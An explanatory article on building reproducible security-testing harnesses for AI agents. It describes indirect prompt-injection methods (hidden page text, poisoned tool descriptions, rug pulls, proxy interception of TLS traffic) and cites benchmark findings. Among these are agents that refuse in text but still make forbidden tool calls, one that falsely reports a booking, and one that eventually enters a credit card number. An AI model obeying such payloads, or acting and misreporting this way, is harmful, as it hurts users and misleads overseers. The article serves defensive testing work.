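# Reproducible Security Testing Harnesses for AI Agents

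## Agents, attacks and test harnesses

A security testing harness is a system that runs an AI agent on a task, exposes it to hostile or faulty material under fixed rules, records what the agent received and did, and determines whether the attack succeeded. Developers use one to test agents before release, and researchers use one to compare agents, models or defences. The need is recent because agents now read email, browse the web, edit files and make payments for their users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A test result is credible only if another team can rerun the test and explain any difference between the two results.

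### One turn of the loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Suppose a user asks an agent when the local library opens on Saturday. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's question and a description of each available tool. It then sends the context to the model, which usually replies first with a tool call. This gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with, in this case a page-fetching tool and the library's web address. The software runs the tool and adds the page's text to the context as an observation, the term for anything the agent receives from outside during a run. It then calls the model again. If the hours are on another page, the loop repeats; otherwise,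 the model writes its answer and the run ends.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same cycle into six steps. Two of them are optional, a lookup in a reference database and written reasoning before the tool call. The paper classes the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and observations as untrusted because the agent's owner does not control their sources. Labels in the context mark where each kind of text starts and stops, but the model processes all of it as a single sequence.

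### Model, scaffold, environment and test harness

A test of the library agent involves four separate things, which published results often blur together.

| Part | What it does | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in the context and returns text or a tool call | The language model itself |
| Scaffold | Builds the prompts, runs the tool calls, enforces permissions | The program that fetches the page and asks the user before it sends any email |
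| Environment | Holds everything the tools can read or change | The library's website, the user's files and mailbox |
| Test harness | Runs, attacks, records and scores the agent | A separate system that alters the page and checks what the agent did next |

An agent is a model and its scaffold together. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines the scaffold by four parts: a loop, which lets the system continue after its first answer; an interface to tools; some management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Without that control, the system's owner has only the model's output as evidence of what happened.

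De Macedo calls this layer the "agent harness", but "harness" also has other meanings. Software testers had long used "test harness" for the scripts and stand-in components that run a program under observation. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word for suites that put a model through standard tasks, and agent developers then used it for the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness (or scaffold)". According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, an evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it, while an agent harness wraps a model to make it act.

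Other sources use "harness" differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the file system and the browser as part of the harness, so its definition includes much of the environment. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* divides the software around the model into "scaffolding", the instructions and tools the model works from, and the "harness", which makes the agent run. From here on, "scaffold" means the software around the model and "harness" means only the testing system, whatever word a source uses.

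### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose the library's page also contains a line, in type too small for a visitor to notice, that asks any AI system reading it to tweet like a bird. When the agent fetches the page to find the opening hours, the line enters its context with the rest of the text, and the agent adds chirping to its answer about Saturday's hours. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a prank with almost this wording on the public web. The prank is harmless, but it lets whoever wrote the page change the behaviour of somebody else's agent. A different line could get the agent to leak a password or make an unwanted payment.

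Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions, called the payload, in material the agent reads while doing legitimate work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can target it without using it directly, and they likened processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. They listed several ways to deliver a payload. An attacker can put it on a page that a search later retrieves, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The attacker can also hide it in an image or use a short first instruction that fetches the rest.

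Conventional programs can keep commands and data in separate channels. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of agents to the lack of this separation. Nothing in an agent's context enforces a difference in rank between sources, so untrusted text can pass for trusted text.

It is less clear how often agents encounter such text outside the laboratory. Google searched an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month and found that the malicious kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it is not possible to tell from a relative rise how common these pages are. The security company Forcepoint found payloads aimed at payment fraud in its own search. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

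### Why a chat test is not enough

What an agent does can differ from what it writes. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says it has reserved a flight when the database contains no reservation. Typing hostile requests into a chat interface and counting the refusals is the easiest way to test a model, but it measures only what the model writes.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured the same split for forbidden actions. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as medicine and finance, tried to get the models to misuse them, and scored the final text and the tool calls separately. In some runs the model refused in its text but made the forbidden call anyway, so a test that scored only the text would have marked the run as a pass. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 219 runs, including some from each of the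 six models.

Chat tests also miss attacks that reach an agent through web pages rather than from the user. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in six scaffold configurations on 505 web tasks, some with a malicious user and some with a malicious page. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3.25% of the harmful user requests but 36.03% of the attacks injected into web pages. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B carried out 57.94% and 27.78%, respectively. Ranking these two models by how they handle harmful user requests would therefore favor Claude Opus 4.5, even though Qwen3-VL-30B resisted injected pages better.

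An agent's resistance to attack also depends on its scaffold, which a chat test leaves out. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o resisted 83.79% of attacks in one scaffold and 42.89% in another. They excluded attacks that failed only because the agent could not do the underlying task, so a difference in competence does not explain the gap. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) isolates the effect better by using one model and an identical code repository. The agent detected the attack in all 10 runs in one scaffold and in 9 of 30 in another. The samples are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference. On a variant of the attack, the second scaffold did better, because each scaffold had a safeguard that the other lacked.

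*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds, and attacks succeeded in 40.0% to 48.6% of cases, depending on the scaffold. The benchmark has only 120 cases, so a difference that size could be due to chance.

Text output can also overstate the risk. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers an open-source agent framework (a scaffold rather than a test harness, despite the name). Attacks that only required the agent to produce certain text succeeded fully in 35.7% of runs, while attacks that required it to take an action succeeded in 2.5%. An agent may repeat an attacker's phrase without sending the email the attacker wanted. A chat score is therefore not a safe upper or lower bound on the risk.

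Testing the whole agent involves more parts that can go wrong. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn that the environment setup and model settings become part of what a test measures, and that a broken harness can look like a failing agent.

### Other threats

An observation that contains no instructions can still do damage, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands won't catch it. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search websites for security holes with the owner's permission. When an agent's trial attack on a login page worked, the harness replaced the site's success message with a rejection, giving the agent false evidence about a real hole. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a simpler fault, in which an injector replaces a tool's result with a response that looks valid but is empty or incomplete.

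Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a written description that the model relies on. *ETDI* (2025) defines a "rug pull" as an attack in which the provider alters a tool after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that current client software does not alert users to the change. Test suites such as *MCPSecBench* (2025) already include the attack. A harness that inspects tool descriptions only at the start of a run will miss it.

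A third danger comes from the agent's own permissions. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges as separate risks. The distinction matters for scoring because an agent can stay on the user's task and still do harm, either by using a legitimate tool destructively or by using leaked credentials to access systems it isn't authorised to use.

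### From simulated worlds to live traffic

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against applications they had built themselves. Such demonstrations don't produce a success rate that others can compare. Early benchmarks measured success rates but simplified the agent. InjecAgent, for example, gave the model a single poisoned tool result and examined its next step.

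Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, let the agent run the whole loop. They built four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools that read and change stored data. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Placeholders in the emails, files and web pages mark where a payload can go. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. With 40 user and 6 injection tasks in the workspace, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking, that gives

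40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629

security cases from 97 user tasks. After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment for the result: did the money move, did the bill get paid? Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as simulator or judge, since a payload good enough to fool the agent might fool that model as well.

AgentDojo measures three rates: the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, the share of attacked cases in which it still solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker's goal succeeds. Models from mid-2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a detector screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones also failed at the attacker's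 task. Those rates are now out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers.

The weakness of a simulation is that somebody has to rebuild the agent's environment inside it. Red Hat, a software company, objected in August 2026 that this tests a copy of the agent rather than the one its owner is about to deploy. By then several teams had moved the attack into the traffic between a working agent and its tools. Red Hat's own MiDojo puts stand-in tools between the two, while *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) rewrites real web pages on their way to the agent. These tests are more realistic than simulations but harder to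 reproduce, because live pages and services change from one run to the next.

### What a repeatable harness has to do

A harness that works on real traffic, and whose results other people can repeat, has seven jobs.

- Intercept. It needs an interception point, a place between agent and world where it can read or change what passes. Otherwise the tester must edit the library's website or build a fake one.
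- Change by rule. A declared rule fixes which responses are eligible for change, how the harness changes them, and on which occasions. "Add the hidden line to the opening-hours page, on the first visit only" is such a rule.
- Record. The trace is the ordered record of a run's observations, model calls, actions and errors. It should hold both the page the server returned and the page the agent received.
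- Judge. An outcome check decides whether the attack succeeded. A delivery check confirms that the payload reached the agent at all, because an agent that never opened the page has resisted nothing.
- Compare. A control run goes through the same harness with the attack switched off. If the agent chirps then too, the hidden line was not the cause.
- Replay. With recorded responses in place of live ones, a second team can put the same observations before an agent months later, after the library has redesigned its site.
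- Contain. A successful attack must not hurt anyone outside the test. Wei and colleagues gave each case a fresh virtual machine and intercepted every outward-facing action, so the agent could try to send a stolen file but the file went nowhere. The tester also has to write down the versions, settings and network policy of each run, since a second team cannot rebuild a set-up it has to guess at.

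## What reproducing a result means and why runs differ

Suppose a team reports that a hidden line on the library's page made its agent email the user's address book to a stranger. A second team runs the same test, and its agent answers the user's question about Saturday and sends no email. Whether the second result counts against the first depends on what the first team claimed would repeat. "Reproducible" can refer to at least four claims about a security test.

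| Claim | In the library example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The same run repeats exactly | The agent makes the same calls and writes the same words in the same order | Control of every input, down to the arithmetic inside the model |
| The same verdict repeats | The agent sends the email again, perhaps by another route | A fixed test and a fixed outcome check |
| The same rate repeats within error | The agent sends the email in about 30 of 100 runs on both occasions | Enough runs, under conditions that do not drift |
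| Another team reaches the same finding with its own set-up | Researchers with a different site and harness also get hidden text to trigger emails | A finding that does not depend on one team's equipment |

A claim that an attack is possible needs none of the four kinds of repetition, as long as the one successful run left good evidence. If an agent empties an account once in fifty runs, the 49 clean runs do not remove the weakness. A claim that an agent resists an attack is a claim about a rate, however the tester words it, because an agent that fails often can still pass a single run. Any claim that one agent, model or defence is safer than another is also about a rate. A general claim, for example that web agents obey hidden text, needs the fourth kind of repetition as well.

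Repeatable verdicts matter most to developers who block a release when a test fails. Otherwise, the same build can pass one run and fail the next. Exact repetition helps an engineer find the step where a run went wrong, but none of these security claims depends on it.

### Levels of comparison

Two runs can reach the same verdict by different routes. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, introduced the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which compares repeated runs of an agent at five levels:

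- Decision: the final label the agent gives, such as "escalate" or "dismiss".
- Tool set: which tools it called, ignoring order and repeats.
- Tool sequence: the tool names in order, with repeats.
- Arguments: the sequence together with the values the agent passed to each tool.
- Results: all of that, plus what each tool returned.

The four tool levels are nested, so two runs with the same sequence must have the same set, but not vice versa. The decision is separate from these levels, because an agent can call the same tools in the same order and still choose a different label. For security tests, the fourth level is often the one that matters. An email to the user and an email to the attacker use the same tool name and differ only in the address, so a harness that stores only tool names cannot distinguish a hijacked run from a normal one.

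Khatchadourian measures agreement by case unanimity. Let R₁ to Rₖ be the records of k runs on case q, and let φ be the chosen level of comparison. Then

U(q) = 1 if φ(R₁) = φ(R₂) = … = φ(Rₖ), and 0 otherwise,

and the reported figure is the average of U over all cases. A score of 84% means that every run agreed on 84% of the cases. It does not mean that 84% of the runs agreed with one another.

The score falls as the number of runs rises, even when the agent stays the same. If an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time, the chance that k runs agree is

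0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ,

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The example also works as a warning about short security tests. If the rarer outcome is a successful attack, three runs will miss it 73% of the time.

The study covers 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In the first task, an agent investigates an alert about a financial transaction, and in the second, it deals with a faulty data record. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the data cases but its tool sequence on only 26%. In one case, the record contained a negative trade price and all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first run also called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. Comparing only the final labels would have missed that call, even if it had been a payment to an attacker.

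Decisions sometimes varied more than tool sequences. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B kept the same tool sequence on 92% of the transaction cases but the same decision on 86%.

The study's percentages have several limitations. Local models had eight runs per case and hosted models three, so unanimity was easier for the hosted models to reach. When the software could not find a valid label in the agent's answer, it filled in a default one ("quarantine" for the data task), and the logs do not show where this happened. Some of the repeated decisions may therefore be repeated failures to read the answer. One model, Granite 3.3, scored 100% on every measure without calling a single tool. The models are also old. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and the Claude versions have identifiers from May 2025. The gap between levels is more useful for deciding how to compare runs than for judging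 how current agents behave.

### How a small difference grows

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent's run as a repeating chain:

state → model output → action → observation → new state.

The state includes the conversation, the agent's memory, its tools and the condition of the outside world. Variation can enter at any step and carry forward, because each round starts from the state the previous one left. If the library agent words a search slightly differently, it may open a different page and never read the hidden line.

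Wu and colleagues recorded a case in which an agent was filling in a job application that also asked for a credit card number. The agent recognised the field as risky and left it blank, but didn't notice that the site had accepted the form, so it filled the form in again. Over several attempts, it went from calling the field unsafe to calling it irrelevant, and finally entered the number. If it had noticed the confirmation the first time, the test would have counted as a successful defence.

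The table lists the main sources of variation and what a tester can do about each.

| Source | What changes | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's random choice of words | A fixed seed where the service offers one; otherwise repeated runs |
| Serving | Rounding inside the model's arithmetic | Special software on the tester's own machines |
| Hosted model | The model, its filters or its default settings | A dated model version, a log of the model that answered, and compared runs close together in time |
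| Scaffold | Prompts, parsing, retries and permissions | A pinned version and a copy of its settings |
| Live content | Web pages, search results and databases | Saved copies or recorded responses |
| Clock | Dates, expiry times and timeouts | A fixed simulated time |
| Leftover state | Files, cookies, memory and accounts from earlier runs | A full reset before every run |

### Variation at temperature zero

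A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and normally draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token. In practice, the output often still varies between runs at this setting, although it should be the same every time.

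The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows two runs whose answers diverge at such a point. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

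Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attributed it to the scheduling of the many threads that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects that explanation. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, even though the threads ran in parallel. According to the lab, the usual cause is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Servers group requests to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may be grouped with different requests each time. GPU programs split sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was, which the user can neither see nor control.

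The dispute matters in practice because random thread timing would be hard to remove, whereas a programmer can make the order of addition independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this and measured the effect. Before the change, it asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them, but at the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With the modified programs, all 1,000 answers were the same. The modified programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate benchmark with a smaller model.

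Other developers have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. However, the method makes outputs match only on the same type of hardware. Two teams with different GPUs can each get identical outputs on every run, yet one team's outputs can differ from the other's, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a system that restricts the arithmetic to operations that every compliant GPU rounds the same way.

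Greater numerical precision also helps. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three answers, and on a set of 500 problems the same model varied by about one point. The models are also old and small, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats batch effects at temperature zero as an open problem.

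All these remedies require control of the machines that run the model, which testers of hosted models don't have. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the outputs still diverged at a small number of positions.

Perfect determinism also limits what a test can measure. A deterministic agent gives each attack the same outcome every time, so a hundred runs of one case provide no more information than one. If real users reach the agent through a busy server, it will take paths that the deterministic version never takes. Testers should therefore remove the variation when tracing a fault, but keep it and repeat the runs when measuring how often the deployed agent fails.

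### Settings and hosted models

Some current models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets the temperature to anything but the default, and LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, reports the same for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 decides when and how much to reason before it answers, and users can choose only among five effort levels. The advice to "set temperature to zero" is out of date for these models, and their run records should include the effort level.

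Software between the harness and the model can also drop a setting without raising an error. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many models, ignores a temperature setting sent to Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic itself would reject the request. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one way of setting the effort level on recent Claude models, but since then it has passed the value on. An unchanged test script that used this setting could therefore have produced different behaviour on June 21 and June 23. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in which a scaffold library treated a temperature of zero as unset, so the model ran at its default, near 1.0.

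Logs can hide the same error. In the DFAH study, Khatchadourian found that the records for the Claude models listed a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent one. A harness should therefore log the request it actually sends, not only the configuration file meant to produce it.

Hosted models can also change under the same name. According to the November 3, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three released models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks it as machine-written. Text from another of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may lack the watermark when the request changes the sampling settings, which suggests that the watermark affects how the model chooses tokens. Anthropic announced this change, but a tester comparing results from October and December has to know to look for it.

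Safety filters are a more serious problem for security tests because they can replace the model partway through. When Anthropic blocks a request to a Claude Fable model, a different model may answer instead. For requests about offensive hacking techniques, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. A payload in a security test can easily resemble such a request, so a published result for Fable could partly describe Opus. Anthropic updated one of these filters on its own platforms on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a time the same request could be filtered differently depending on where the tester sent it.

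The simplest safeguard is to log both the model name the harness requested and the name the service reported in its response for every call. If the names differ, the run belongs in a different group. Matching names don't prove that nothing changed, because the service may not report every substitution, and the name doesn't show whether a filter was added or the serving software changed. Open-weight models have a similar problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same weights have performed differently at different providers, so the log should also include the provider's name.

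### The effect of the scaffold

The largest measured differences come from the scaffold. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o's resistance to attack differed by about 41 percentage points between the best scaffold and the worst. When they repeated the full benchmark three times with two of the models to see how much chance contributed, the standard deviation across repeats averaged only 1.73 points.

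The small figure applies only to the overall rate. Individual tasks may still have changed outcome between repeats, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out, so the result supports the third claim in the opening table but does not settle the second.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how the scaffold, the model and the pairing of the two affect the odds of resisting an attack, accounting for differences in task difficulty. All three effects were far too large to be chance. The effect of the pairing means that how much safety a scaffold adds or removes depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the most attacks overall, 77.10% against 60.88% for GPT-4o, but in the scaffold Agent-E, GPT-4o resisted 83.79% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 75.19%. A second team that tested the two models only in Agent-E would correctly report the opposite ranking.

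Comparing the scaffolds is complicated because the scores leave out attacks that failed because the agent was incompetent. Agent-E handled only 61.33% of the tasks, while Skyvern 2.0, which has much weaker resistance, handled 85.25%, so their scores cover different sets of tasks. Wu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by relabelling the excluded cases in the most extreme ways. The effects of scaffold and model remained, though the size of the gap between any two scaffolds is less certain.

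Wu and colleagues found that small edits to a scaffold's prompts changed test results. They kept GPT-4o as the model and changed one part at a time, using samples of 100 tasks. Agent-E's first step, which interprets the user's request, stopped 75.61% of harmful requests with its own detailed prompt and 53.85% with a less detailed prompt from Skyvern 2.0. Skyvern 1.0's planning step stopped 70.73% of the web-page attacks that reached it, but 54.05% after the researchers deleted an instruction to keep to the user's goal. A routine software update could contain either edit, so a tester should record the scaffold's exact version and prompts, and treat an update as a new agent.

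Some unsafe behaviour did not depend on the payload. The benchmark includes pages with a risky element but no injected instruction, such as a course-selection form with a field for a credit card number. Agents using the SeeAct scaffold took the unsafe action on 50.00% of such pages in the injection category and on 49.37% of the pages with an explicit payload. Another team could reproduce SeeAct's attack success rate exactly and still wrongly attribute it to the payload. A control run without the payload would expose this error.

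The study used only controlled pages, which made the comparison fair but excluded the changes a live site would add. It ran the scaffolds with their default settings and did not cover attacks through malicious tools.

### Pinning and resetting the environment

El Filali and Bedar argue that an agent's input includes its prompt, its tool interfaces and the starting state of its environment, such as files, caches and stand-in services. If any of these differ between two runs, the runs are different tests.

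Pinning keeps the software the same between runs by specifying exact versions. Testers usually package the scaffold, its libraries and the test site as images, which are saved file systems that can start identical copies on any machine. An image often has a label such as "latest", which can later point to different contents, so pinning uses the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents themselves. The Granite model in the DFAH study also carried the label "latest", and Khatchadourian warns that local model names of this kind do not identify a fixed set of weights.

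Before each run, the harness should restore the target (the website, mailbox or bank that the agent will use) from a saved copy, so that every run starts with the same data. This step is known as reseeding. Without it, a payment made in the first run lowers the balance available in the second, and a task to pay the rent may fail for lack of funds. The agent also needs a fresh workspace, with an empty working folder, a new browser profile and no memories from earlier runs.

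Leftover state is most dangerous when it carries the attack. Suppose the library agent saves the hidden line to its long-term notes during an attacked run. In the next run, a control, the agent reads its notes and starts chirping. Because the payload survived the reset, the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent chirps without being attacked. Some of this state may be stored outside the tester's machines. Since November 2, 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta feature that keeps a conversation on its servers between requests, so a harness that uses it must also start a new conversation for each run.

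Runs can also differ because of the date and time, which are easy to overlook. The answer to "Is the library open on Saturday?" may change in a holiday week, and a login token that worked in March may have expired by June. A harness can give the agent a fixed simulated date, but secure connections to live sites may then fail because their certificates are valid only between certain dates. Timeouts also depend on real time, so a slow response can trigger a retry, which gives the agent another chance to obey the payload or notice it.

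*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts everything a run depends on into three classes: steps that always give the same result, material that a tester can capture and replay, and changing inputs that nobody captured. A live web page belongs in the second class if the harness stored it, and otherwise in the third. Even a perfect rerun from stored material shows only that the run is consistent with its own record, and the live site may have changed completely since. Khatchadourian adds that the agent may request something on a second run that it never requested on the first, so the tester must decide in advance how the harness will respond.

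### Verifying a run that nobody can repeat

Even with every precaution, a run on a hosted model may not be repeatable. Zhou (2026) argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that software alone cannot verify such a run. If nobody can regenerate an agent's output, even approximately, no later check can show whether the declared model or an attacker's substitute produced it. Zhou concludes that agents in sensitive roles should be built to produce repeatable output.

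The proposed check reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose a substitute model differs noticeably from the original on a share ε of prompts. It passes n independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, then with confidence 1 − α,

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

At 99% confidence (α = 0.01), 50 successful checks limit the share to about 9%, and 200 limit it to 2.3%. The bound assumes that the checks resemble the prompts the agent receives in use. It offers little protection against a substitute that misbehaves only on one rare trigger.

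Zhou's measurements show how hard the comparison is. Across nine models, the character-level match between repeated outputs ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhou sets the passing threshold for prose at 0.10 to allow for rewording, but outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average, so a typical substitute model would pass. Zhou found that no single threshold worked well for code, and combined four measures of similarity instead.

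Zhou acknowledges that the argument applies only to verification by rerunning software. Without a second run, special hardware can certify which program ran, and a cryptographic proof can show that a computation followed the declared steps. In one system, the proof takes about two minutes per interaction.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, reject the demand for repetition more broadly. Their subject is software development, where two different patches can satisfy the same requirement. In their account, a process needs a record that explains how each accepted state arose from the previous one and why it passed the checks. Two results are equivalent if they agree on the properties that matter to the next step. If π is the function that picks out those properties, y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). For a bank agent under attack, π might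 return the recipient and amount of every transfer and ignore the wording of the agent's messages.

The two positions concern different questions. If the bank's own ledger shows a transfer to the attacker's account, the transfer happened, even if no model ever produces that sequence of calls again. Wu and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence when they recorded clicks and form entries on the web page instead of trusting each agent's log. But Zhou is right that a ledger cannot establish which model ordered the transfer. A digital signature can't establish this either, because it proves who sent a message but not how the sender produced it. One record also can't show that the hidden line caused the transfer, or how often it would do so. Those claims need control runs and repeated trials, but no single run has to repeat exactly.

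*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, similarly separates re-execution, which sends recorded inputs to a live model and may get a different answer, from reconstruction, which rebuilds the original run from a sealed record. When reconstruction uses the stored model responses, it gives the same result every time.

An independent record can therefore replace repetition as proof that an attack succeeded, but only if it is complete. In the DFAH study, the software rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and left their lists of tool outputs empty, which removed evidence that might have explained the changes. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes an automatic check for such gaps. It rates replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence. The check establishes only that the evidence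 is present, so a log that wrongly gives the temperature as zero could still pass.

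## Where a harness can intercept an agent's traffic

A harness can record or change only the traffic that passes through it, so its interception point (where it sits between the agent and the outside world) limits what a test can find. The library's page travels over the network to the page-fetching tool, then to the scaffold, then to the model. A harness can insert the hidden line at any of these points or simulate the whole route.

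| Interception point | What it sees | What it misses | What must change in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Requests and responses that cross the network | Local files, local tools and traffic that avoids the proxy | Its network settings and list of trusted certificates |
| Stand-in tool server | Each tool call, its arguments and its result | Anything the agent does without those tools | Its tool configuration |
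| Wrapper around the browser or environment | Each action and observation that uses the environment's interface | Activity outside that interface | It must run inside the wrapped environment |
| Direct insertion into the model's context | The exact text the model reads and writes | Real effects, and often the scaffold's own checks | The tester replaces the scaffold or redirects its model calls |
| Fully simulated world | The complete state of the world before and after the run | Whatever the builders left out | Its tools must work on simulated data |

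Where a harness intercepts traffic can change which of two models looks safer. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* reports an experiment that placed the same payload in a tool's output and in that tool's description. Among the 13 models, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order between the two positions. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 8.8% of cases through the output and 74.6% through the description, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. A harness that can rewrite only tool outputs would therefore rank Gemini-3-Flash as much safer than GPT-4.1. For most of the models, testing outputs alone missed little risk (the median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points), but a tester can't know in advance which models are the exceptions.

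### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

A network proxy forwards the agent's requests to the real server and passes the responses back. Most websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, so an ordinary proxy cannot read the data it forwards. To prevent impersonation, TLS also requires the server to present a certificate, a digital document that ties its name to its encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it.

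Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, built a tool that puts faults and attacks into the traffic of web agents. It relies on the open-source proxy program mitmproxy, which includes a certificate authority of its own. The tester adds this authority to the trusted list on the test machine. A page request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's browser asks the proxy to open a connection to the library's site, and the proxy agrees.
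2. The browser begins an encrypted connection and names the site it wants.
3. The proxy pauses that connection, opens a separate encrypted connection to the real site and reads the site's certificate.
4. The proxy makes a new certificate with the same names, signs it with the test authority and shows it to the browser, which accepts it.
5. The browser sends its request. The proxy decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the library's server.
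6. The proxy decrypts the server's response, changes it if a rule applies, and encrypts it for the browser.

The traffic travels over two encrypted connections and is readable between them, an arrangement Kara and colleagues call "split TLS". Neither the website nor the agent's code changes.

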